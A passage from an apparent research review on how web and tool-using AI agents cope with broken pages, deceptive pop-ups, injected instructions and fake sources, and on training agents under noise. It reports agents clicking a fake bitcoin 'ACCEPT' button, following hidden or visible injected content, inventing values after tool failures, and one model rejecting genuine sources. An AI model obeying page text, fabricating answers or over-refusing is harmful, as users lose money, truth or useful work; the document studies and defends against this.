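In the experiment closest to a broken page, the user asked for a product within a certain price range, but some product descriptions didn't include a price. Five models chose the product from the preferred shop 69–96% of the time, and some justified this by assuming that the shop was usually cheap. When both descriptions included the same price within the user's range, every model chose the preferred shop's product less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Adding a statement that the shop's address had no relation to the price made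 almost no difference.

A price box that fails to load leaves the same information missing. If a script error hides the prices at both a large shop and a small one, an agent may assume that the large shop's price is acceptable and rule out the small shop. Song and colleagues did not test failed pages, but their results suggest that an unfamiliar site would lose more customers to the same fault than a familiar one.

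Training can produce such a habit. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products, and put the name of one invented shop on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. They showed no preference when the better products in training came from both shops equally often. Training data in which broken pages always contain false information could similarly teach a model to treat an error message as a sign that a page's information is false.

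### Choosing among look-alikes

When a barrier blocks a page, agents in Liu and colleagues' AgentHeal benchmark have to tell acceptable substitutes from look-alikes. The benchmark's "audit accuracy" is the success rate on tasks where another version or a look-alike competes with the best source. It averaged 31.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest at 50.6%, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 at 49.0% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 46.0%. GPT-4o-mini scored 9.9%.

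In the other 68% of cases, the agent may have failed because it believed a look-alike, gave up too early, broke an access rule, ran out of steps or used another version without saying so. An agent can also score well by correctly giving no answer when only look-alikes are available. This probably explains much of Claude Haiku 5.5's audit accuracy, since it seldom found an acceptable substitute.

The access rules and reporting checklist that improved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's other scores also raised its audit accuracy from 50.6% to 64.3%. Having to label every substitute as the same version, another version or unrelated may prompt the agent to make a comparison it would otherwise skip. Running the model in Claude Code without the checklist raised its accuracy only to 54.3%.

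### The deceptive pop-up

The question of safety differs from the others because a wrong answer can harm the user even if the agent never reports a false fact. *WAREX*, the proxy that injects network and server errors, can also add a pop-up. In one test, *WAREX* offered free bitcoin in a window with a large green "ACCEPT" button that led to an unrelated website. Three models met it in all 112 tasks of the REAL benchmark:

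| Model | Clicked the button | Reported a problem at once | Reported a problem later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 2.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.6% | 13.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 98.2% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In most runs the agent ended by reporting that the task was infeasible, but usually only after the click. In some, it continued its task on the wrong website, including one where it typed "laptop" into the search bar of a site for pranks.

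The agents may have clicked more from a habit of clearing pop-ups than from a belief in the free bitcoin offer. They usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups with a close button. In the bitcoin test, the preferred response was to report the task as infeasible immediately, which suggests that the window could not be closed safely. An agent that has learned to press whatever button removes an obstacle will press this one too, and if the button leads to a malicious site, the user faces the same risk whatever the reason for the click.

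These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better. In the closest recent study, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on manipulated search results instead of pop-ups. The attacker tried to make the agent recommend a particular product or service. Overall, this succeeded in 0.0% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

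### Why error text has no authority

Suppose the kettle page contains a grey box headed "SYSTEM ERROR 401" that says all automated assistants must re-enter the customer's card number to continue. The box is part of the web page, though it may look like a message from the agent's own software. Anyone who can write to the page could have put it there, including a stranger who posted a review.

An agent should take instructions from its user and from the developer who set it up. It reads web pages on their behalf, so it should treat the text of a page as data. But a language model receives everything as one sequence of text, and a page can imitate the wording and layout of a real instruction. The agent's software therefore has to mark where the page begins and ends, and the model has to learn that nothing between those marks can change its instructions, however official it looks.

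Data can still be useful. A message to try again in 30 seconds is a claim about the server, and waiting serves the user's goal and does little harm if the claim is false. The request for a card number is also a claim, that the shop needs the number again. If it is false, the user may lose money, so the agent should check it with the user. The site's owner can also set limits on how visitors use the site, which is why AgentHeal penalises agents that ignore a notice against automated access. Such a notice can be a reason to stop, but text on a page never gives the agent permission to spend the user's money or reveal private data.

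Newer models seem to have learned part of this distinction, since they can refuse a page's commands but still rely too much on its claims. Chen and colleagues hid text in a page's HTML where a person wouldn't see it. Hidden commands to the agent succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average. When the hidden text presented the same recommendation as a factual finding, the average was 2.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash followed it in 18.2% of cases. Visible false evidence succeeded much more often. A single page that imitated an official institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases, and three pages that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%.

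Additional supporting pages had an effect only if they appeared to come from different sources, whereas in Schuster and colleagues' experiment with older open models, repeating one source also had an effect. Ignoring repetition is an improvement, but an attacker can easily create several sites. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that unreliable websites appear fairly often in ordinary search results, so agents will encounter some even when nobody has targeted them.

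### Trusting too much and trusting too little

An agent that distrusts everything avoids deception but is useless. Models that otherwise seem equally safe can trust fake sources or reject genuine ones. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, agents had to recommend add-on software for other agents. When there were several fake sources, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, rejected the genuine agent program OpenClaw in 8 of 10 cases where there was no attack. These samples are tiny, but they show why a test with only bad sources can't establish whether an agent judges trust well.

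Ratings of news sites show the same problem on a larger scale. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and compared their verdicts with those of NewsGuard, whose staff rate news sites. The models recognised 85–97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable.

That error rate becomes serious when most sites are reliable. Suppose an agent visits 1,000 sites, of which 10% are unreliable. It rejects 97 of the 100 unreliable sites and 297 of the 900 reliable ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. The researchers used only sites whose homepages had enough text, and removed scripts and styling first. A half-loaded homepage would have given the models even less information.

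Small and old sites are likely to suffer most from excessive caution. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the domains agents cite tend to rank higher than the domains in their search results overall. That ranking mostly reflects popularity, which isn't the same as accuracy. However, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that search engines based on language models return a wider variety of domains than traditional search engines do.

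Many visible faults are poor reasons to reject a site. Invalid HTML is so common, even among the most visited websites, that its value of $r$ for inaccurate content must be close to 1. A volunteer's site about old kettles may have broken images and a 1990s layout, yet also hold the only surviving scan of a manual. If an agent rejects that site and relies on a polished shop site that has copied the wrong specification, the user gets a worse answer.

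How cautious an agent should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $a$ be the cost of using a wrong page and $b$ the cost of discarding a right one. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the page is right, using it is better than discarding it when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b.$$

For the kettle price, where $p$ is 67%, the agent should use the page as long as a wrong price does less than twice as much harm as a lost source. If either mistake would waste ten minutes of the user's time, using the page wastes 3.3 minutes on average and discarding it wastes 6.7. A check that establishes whether the price is right in less than 3.3 minutes is better than both. For a request to enter a card number, $a$ is so large that even a small doubt justifies asking the user.

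### A test with leaked error output

Like the noise experiments, these studies never compare the same page with and without a leaked stack trace. The tool-error studies replace the result with an error message, and the credibility studies change the text, source or ranking.

An experiment could use product pages with known facts and independently vary whether the price is right, whether the list of products is complete, whether the shop is well known, and whether and where an error trace appears. Some pages would have an ordinary paragraph of the same length in place of the trace, to separate the effect of an error from that of extra text. Each agent would see the pages as HTML, extracted text and screenshots, and a group of people would see the same screenshots.

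The researchers should ask the agent to estimate separately how accurate, complete, current and safe each page is, and should also observe what it does. Wan and colleagues found little connection between the passages that models called convincing and those that changed their answers, so an agent's stated trust alone would be an unreliable measure. To test whether the agent recognizes outdated or unsafe pages, some pages would show an old price or request a card number too early. The researchers would then record actions such as using the price, checking it, warning the user or leaving the site.

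The analysis would have to distinguish better judgment from greater caution. Suppose an agent accepts 95% of correct prices and 40% of wrong ones on clean pages, but 60% and 5% on pages with a trace. With the trace, it accepts fewer wrong prices but rejects more correct ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 55 points. The trace has made the agent more cautious but not much better at telling correct prices from wrong ones.

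The test would need about 1,100 independent runs for each version of the page to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in how often agents accept correct prices. Showing the same products with and without a trace would reduce that number. Researchers could then measure how much a trace changes an agent's belief, but to judge whether the change is the right size, they would also need real data on how often pages with traces contain wrong prices.

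## Experiments in training agents to cope with corrupted pages

Instructions restore only part of the performance that an agent loses to faults, so researchers have also tried to train agents to handle them, usually by adding faults to the training tasks. The clearest results come from agents that call tools, such as a shop's order system, and from an agent that operates a desktop computer. Training on live websites exposes an agent to real faults, but the main project that does this shields the agent from many of them.

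### Learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behavior more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. The reward usually comes at the end and is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

A single reward is hard to interpret, because any agent succeeds at easy tasks. The model therefore attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rollout's advantage is

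$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes the steps in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. All steps in a rollout share one advantage, so a sensible reload becomes slightly less likely if the agent later fails for another reason. These errors should largely cancel out over many rollouts. When every rollout in a group has the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

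Faults make the comparison less fair. Suppose an agent looks up the price of the invented Alder K2 kettle eight times, four on a working site and four on a copy where some pages fail. It succeeds three times on the working site and once on the faulty copy. As one group, the eight attempts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. As two groups of four, they have means of 0.75 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of about 0.43.

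| Attempt | Advantage in one group of eight | Advantage in two groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the working site | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Failure on the working site | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Success on the faulty site | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Failure on the faulty site | −1.00 | −0.58 |

When both sites share a single group, the advantages on the faulty site add up to −2 and those on the working site to +2. Training would then discourage much of what the agent did on the faulty site, even though the site itself caused some of the failures. When each site has its own group, the advantages on each site add up to zero. The one success on the faulty site, which may include a useful recovery, then counts three times as much as a success on the working site.

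### NoisyAgent

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, use separate groups in a training method called NoisyAgent. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts each task dozens of times. At first all attempts are clean, and later up to half of them are noisy.
2. In a noisy attempt, the simulated customer may be vague, inconsistent or long-winded. Another language model may also alter some of the tool results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, or adding misleading or redundant information. The task always remains solvable.
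3. The training program calculates advantages separately for the clean and noisy attempts.
4. It compares the success rates of the two groups on the same tasks. When the gap falls below 0.05, or 5 percentage points, it makes the noise stronger and adds more noisy attempts.

In the kettle example, the gap is 75 − 25 = 50 points, so the noise would stay at its current level.

The fixed threshold is unreliable for models that complete few tasks. A model that completes only 4% of clean tasks always has a gap below 5 points, even if noise makes it fail every task. Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two open models in the experiment, completed less than 2% of the travel tasks before training, so on those tasks the rule could raise the noise before the model had learned anything. A threshold based on the relative drop would avoid this.

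Chen and colleagues tested the models on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. They took the noisy versions from AgentNoiseBench. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates after the same kind of reinforcement learning with and without noise.

| Tasks | Noisy test, trained without noise | Noisy test, trained with noise | Clean test, trained without noise | Clean test, trained with noise |
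|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline | 32.5% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Telecom | 34.4% | 38.4% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Delivery | 16.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| In-store | 15.0% | 16.3% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Travel | 2.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

On noisy retail tasks, the model trained with noise succeeded in 166 of 456 runs, compared with 145 for the model trained without it. That difference alone could be due to chance. But the noise-trained model did better in all six areas, on both the noisy and the clean tests, and the larger Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. The effect is therefore probably real, although these comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models.

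Retention, the success rate with noise divided by the success rate without it, measures robustness separately from general skill. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B's retention was 68% both before any reinforcement learning and after training without noise, so that training made the model better at the tasks but no more robust. Training with noise raised retention to 76%.

Chen and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time, using the delivery tasks:

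| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5% | 22.25% |
| Noise at a fixed strength | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| No noise | 16.0% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Putting noise in every rollout cancelled most of the benefit of training, even on clean tasks. One possible reason is that the model succeeded too rarely to learn much, since the training program drops groups in which every attempt fails. Raising the noise gradually seems to matter less. It gained 1.5 points over noise of fixed strength, or six more successes in 400 runs, which could easily be chance.

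*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model while replacing up to 10% of tool results with a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the model without any faults. Low failure rates during training made little difference to its success, while higher ones reduced it. The experiment didn't test whether the model had become better at handling failures.

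In the NoisyAgent logs, the model trained with noise made an average of 11.4 tool calls on noisy retail tasks, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote about twice as much. In one example, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while the shop's system kept producing errors. The untrained model found both orders but then began recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The model trained with noise returned both items.

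Chen and colleagues examined 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed and the noise-trained model completed. In 78% of them, the untrained model collected all the necessary information but didn't take the final action. The comparison leaves out the model trained without noise, so ordinary training might also have corrected some of these failures.

### Noise training in a much larger model

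The results in Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) suggest that the method also works for a model with 560 billion parameters. As in NoisyAgent, the training adds unclear user messages and faulty tool results, keeps every task solvable, and increases the noise as the model adapts. Some researchers at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, also worked on NoisyAgent, so this isn't an independent replication.

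| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

On VitaBench, training without noise nearly tripled the clean score, but retention fell from 63% to 47%. The model had learned skills that worked much better in a clean environment than in a noisy one. Training with noise raised retention to 70%. The two trained models had almost the same clean scores, 28.6% and 29.3%, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the difference in retention.

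Meituan's result is also less likely to come from practice on the test tasks, because the company generated its training environments automatically, across more than 20 subject areas. Chen and colleagues describe generated tasks in the main text of NoisyAgent, but their appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks they used for testing. If the appendix is right, the comparison between training with and without noise is still fair, because both models practised on the same tasks. But the scores would be a poor guide to how either model handles unfamiliar tasks.

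### AgentHijack's training and checker

AgentHijack, which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests agents that see a desktop through screenshots. The researchers also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine models they tested, and added a second model role, an "onlooker", to check the environment. The table compares the original agent with the complete system.

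| Corruption | What happens | Original agent | Training and checker | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24.2% | 27.8% | +3.6 |
| Pop-ups | A window tells the agent where to click | 10.3% | 21.5% | +11.2 |
| Resolution | The screenshot shrinks to half its width and height | 11.7% | 12.5% | +0.8 |
| Marks | 50 red stars appear on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% | +4.0 |
| Subtitles | A line of text appears at the bottom | 22.8% | 26.5% | +3.7 |
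| Multiple apps | An unrelated program opens | 19.3% | 21.2% | +1.9 |
| Accidental touch | Something other than the agent clicks a button | 22.5% | 24.4% | +1.8 |
| Minimised apps | All windows disappear | 20.8% | 24.5% | +3.7 |
| Network error | The computer loses its outside connection | 22.0% | 23.1% | +1.1 |
| Verification | The screen is locked | 10.5% | 20.2% | +9.7 |
| Average of all ten rows | | 18.7% | 22.9% | +4.2 |

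The published averages include the clean tasks. On corrupted tasks alone, success rose from 18.1% to 22.3%, and the relative drop caused by corruption shrank from 25% to 20%.

Nearly all of this extra robustness comes from pop-ups and locked screens. For the other seven corruptions, average success rose from 20.3% to 22.8%, a gain of 2.4 points. That is less than the gain on clean tasks, so retention for these seven fell slightly, from 84% to 82%. The system improved at desktop work in general but became no more robust to these seven corruptions.

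During training, the agent made four attempts at each task, each with a randomly chosen visual corruption, such as a pop-up or subtitles. Sun and colleagues calculated advantages for all four together. Successes were rare, so they stored them, and when all four attempts failed, they replaced one with a stored success to give the agent something to learn from.

The training tasks probably overlap with the test tasks. Sun and colleagues sampled 128 tasks from AgentHijack itself and don't describe a separate test set. If these were 128 different desktop tasks, they make up 35% of the 369 that AgentHijack takes from OSWorld. The clean gain of 3.6 points corresponds to about 13 more completed tasks, which a 10-point improvement on the practised tasks alone could explain. Because of the overlap, we can't tell how much the agent would gain on new tasks.

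By default, the checker is the same trained model with different instructions. After each action, it compares the screenshots and describes what changed, which helps the agent notice when a window has vanished for some outside reason. Before the task starts, it examines the screen for problems. Its instructions list two, a locked screen and a missing network connection, which are the only environment faults in the benchmark. When it reports one, the agent continues in a repaired environment.

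The gain on locked screens therefore shows that the model can often recognise a fault that its instructions describe, but not that it would notice an unlisted fault, such as a stack trace on a product page, or find a way around a fault that nobody repairs. A checker that recognises listed faults could still be useful, because an agent that starts by asking its user to log in wastes fewer steps than one that keeps clicking on a locked screen.

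The score improved by only 1.1 points on network errors, the corruption most like a failed page load. There was little room for improvement, since these errors had lowered the original agent's score by just 2.2 points, presumably because many desktop tasks don't need the internet. The checker may also have missed some of them because it examines the screen before the agent starts, when there may be no failed page to see yet.

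The pop-up result is more relevant to misleading web pages. The default pop-up has a message telling the agent to click at a given position to install an extension, and the trained system succeeded twice as often as the original agent. It also did better than the original when Sun and colleagues changed the message. But training included pop-ups from the same program, so one with a different design might still mislead the trained system.

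### Training on live websites

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained browsing agents on real websites. Their 4-billion-parameter model initially completed 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks. Training it to imitate 412 successful runs by a larger model raised this to 47.0%, and reinforcement learning on about 2,200 further tasks raised it to 67.0%.

These scores don't measure how well the agent copes with broken sites, because the official tests used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. In a second set of tests without the service, Yang and colleagues left out runs that ended because of blocked pages or lost connections.

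The training software also shields the agent from many faults:

- Before training, the researchers removed tasks on unstable and rarely visited websites.
- If the first page doesn't load, the software tries again several times. This deals with connection errors, slow scripts and temporary bot checks.
- The software can put an unreachable host on a blacklist, so that later training avoids it.
- A run that ends in an environment error gets a reward of zero, or the software excludes it from the update.
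- The software discards any group in which all attempts have the same reward, including groups in which a site blocked every attempt.

If a server goes down during an otherwise sensible attempt, the agent gets zero reward, which discourages sensible actions. Broken sites also waste computing time.

But the agent misses some useful lessons. Suppose the kettle shop returns a 503 error on the first request and works on the second. The software reloads the page, so the agent never sees the error or learns that reloading helps. If the shop is down for every attempt, the software drops the whole group, and the agent doesn't learn to look elsewhere or report the problem. It can learn to handle a fault only if the automatic retries don't fix it and it affects some attempts more than others.

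Some faults still reach the agent. Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "CAPTCHA" and "access denied", and found that the share of steps with such remarks rose from 14.2% to 23.7% during training. The average run also shortened from 14.0 to 8.9 steps, so the number of such steps per run hardly changed ($14.0 \times 0.142 \approx 2.0$ before and $8.9 \times 0.237 \approx 2.1$ after). The agent cut other steps, but the figures don't show that it became better at noticing blocks.

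Blocks remained a major problem without the commercial service. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs from several stages of training and attributed 51 to access restrictions, CAPTCHAs and other problems with the environment.

The reward can also favour invented answers over honest reports. Suppose a verification page blocks the kettle shop in all five attempts of a group, and the agent reports the block in four but makes up a price in the fifth. If the judge model rejects the invented price, all five rewards are zero and the software discards the group. If it wrongly accepts the price, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the invented answer has an advantage of +2.0 and each honest report −0.5. Neither outcome reinforces honest reporting. The judge receives three recent screenshots, which should make such mistakes uncommon, but automatic graders have accepted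 invented answers on WebVoyager.

The software probably helps agents learn to handle faults by sending them a short message after each action, for example that a click had no visible effect or that a page failed to load because of a protocol error. In a version of the training limited to 15 steps per run, removing these messages lowered success on Online-Mind2Web by 8 points.

### Rewarding an honest report

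None of these training methods rewards an agent for correctly reporting that it can't complete a task. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that failed tool calls make an agent less likely to succeed later if they stay in its record of earlier steps, so its training method rewards valid calls as well as task completion. This should reduce careless errors, but it doesn't teach the agent what to tell the user when a failure is unavoidable. If a failed page load counted as an invalid call, the reward might discourage a sensible second attempt.

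Some benchmarks could supply suitable training tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes a task impossible by removing the tools that every successful run used. The equivalent for browsing would be to remove every page that contains the needed fact. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) introduces a test that starts after a tool has failed and checks whether the final report claims more than the agent observed.

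Training may not be necessary for failures that the agent's software clearly reports. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents mostly invented values when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure, and one extra sentence in the prompt reduced dishonest answers about tenfold. Training would probably help more with faults that have no clear signal, such as a soft 404 or a product list that stops halfway.

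A reward based on AgentHeal's definition of success would give the agent a reason to stop when it can't complete a task. Suppose the manufacturer has deleted the kettle's manual and no acceptable copy exists. The agent reports this in two of five attempts and invents a capacity in the other three. If an honest report gets a reward of 1 and an invention gets 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The honest reports then have an advantage of +1.22 and the inventions −0.82. If only completed tasks were rewarded, all five attempts would get zero and the honest reports would have no advantage.

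The reward must depend on whether the fault is real, or the agent could earn it by declaring every difficult task impossible. Let $q$ be the probability, from the agent's point of view, that no acceptable source exists, and let $s$ be its chance of finding a source if there is one. If a correct report and a correct answer both earn 1, and everything else earns 0, reporting is better than continuing the search when

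$$q > (1-q)\,s.$$

An agent that finds an existing source 80% of the time would therefore stop once $q$ exceeds 44%. To learn to estimate $q$ from what it sees, the agent would need to train on many requests in versions with and without a working source, as in AgentHeal.

### From noise training to web pages

The case for noise training would be stronger if the noise in the tests differed more from the noise in training. All four types of tool noise in NoisyAgent also appear in AgentNoiseBench, which adds only erroneous output, and several researchers worked on both projects. A model could have learned to recognise the typical style of this noise. The same concern applies to AgentHijack's pop-ups.

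Most of the practice also involves tools or desktop programs rather than websites. When a tool fails, the error usually replaces a short result, so the agent is unlikely to miss it. On a web page, the error may appear next to a correct price, among tens of thousands of tokens of HTML. Meituan's model scored 73.1% on BrowseComp, but the company's comparison of training with and without noise includes no browsing tests.

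The solvability rule also limits what an agent can learn. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier robustness tests for assuming that an agent can overcome most problems by retrying, waiting or closing a distraction. NoisyAgent and Meituan's training are similar in that every task can be completed. An agent trained only on such tasks has no reason to give up on a deleted page, and may become more persistent when it should stop.

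Recovering from a fault also differs from judging how far to trust a damaged source. An agent can learn to reload after a 503 without learning whether a stack trace makes a price less reliable. Misleading tool results come closest to teaching that judgment, since an agent that believes a wrong baggage allowance will fail the task. But Chen and colleagues report one score for all types of noise combined, including unclear customer messages. Their example of the returned keyboard and mouse suggests that the model learned to finish what it had started, but doesn't show that it got better at doubting false information.

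On this evidence, similar training would probably help browsing agents with temporary errors and familiar pop-ups, but we have much less reason to expect it to help them judge what to trust. Researchers could test this directly by training agents with error pages and pop-ups, then evaluating them on unfamiliar websites with other faults, such as shortened product lists and leaked stack traces. They would need to give a second set of agents the same amount of training without faults. They should also report scores on pages without faults, so that a general improvement isn't mistaken for robustness.

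Each kind of training would also need several runs, since two models trained the same way can differ by chance. That seems feasible for small models. Yang and colleagues' main training run took about 300 hours of computing time on Nvidia's B200 chips, so five runs with faults and five without would take about 3,000 hours.
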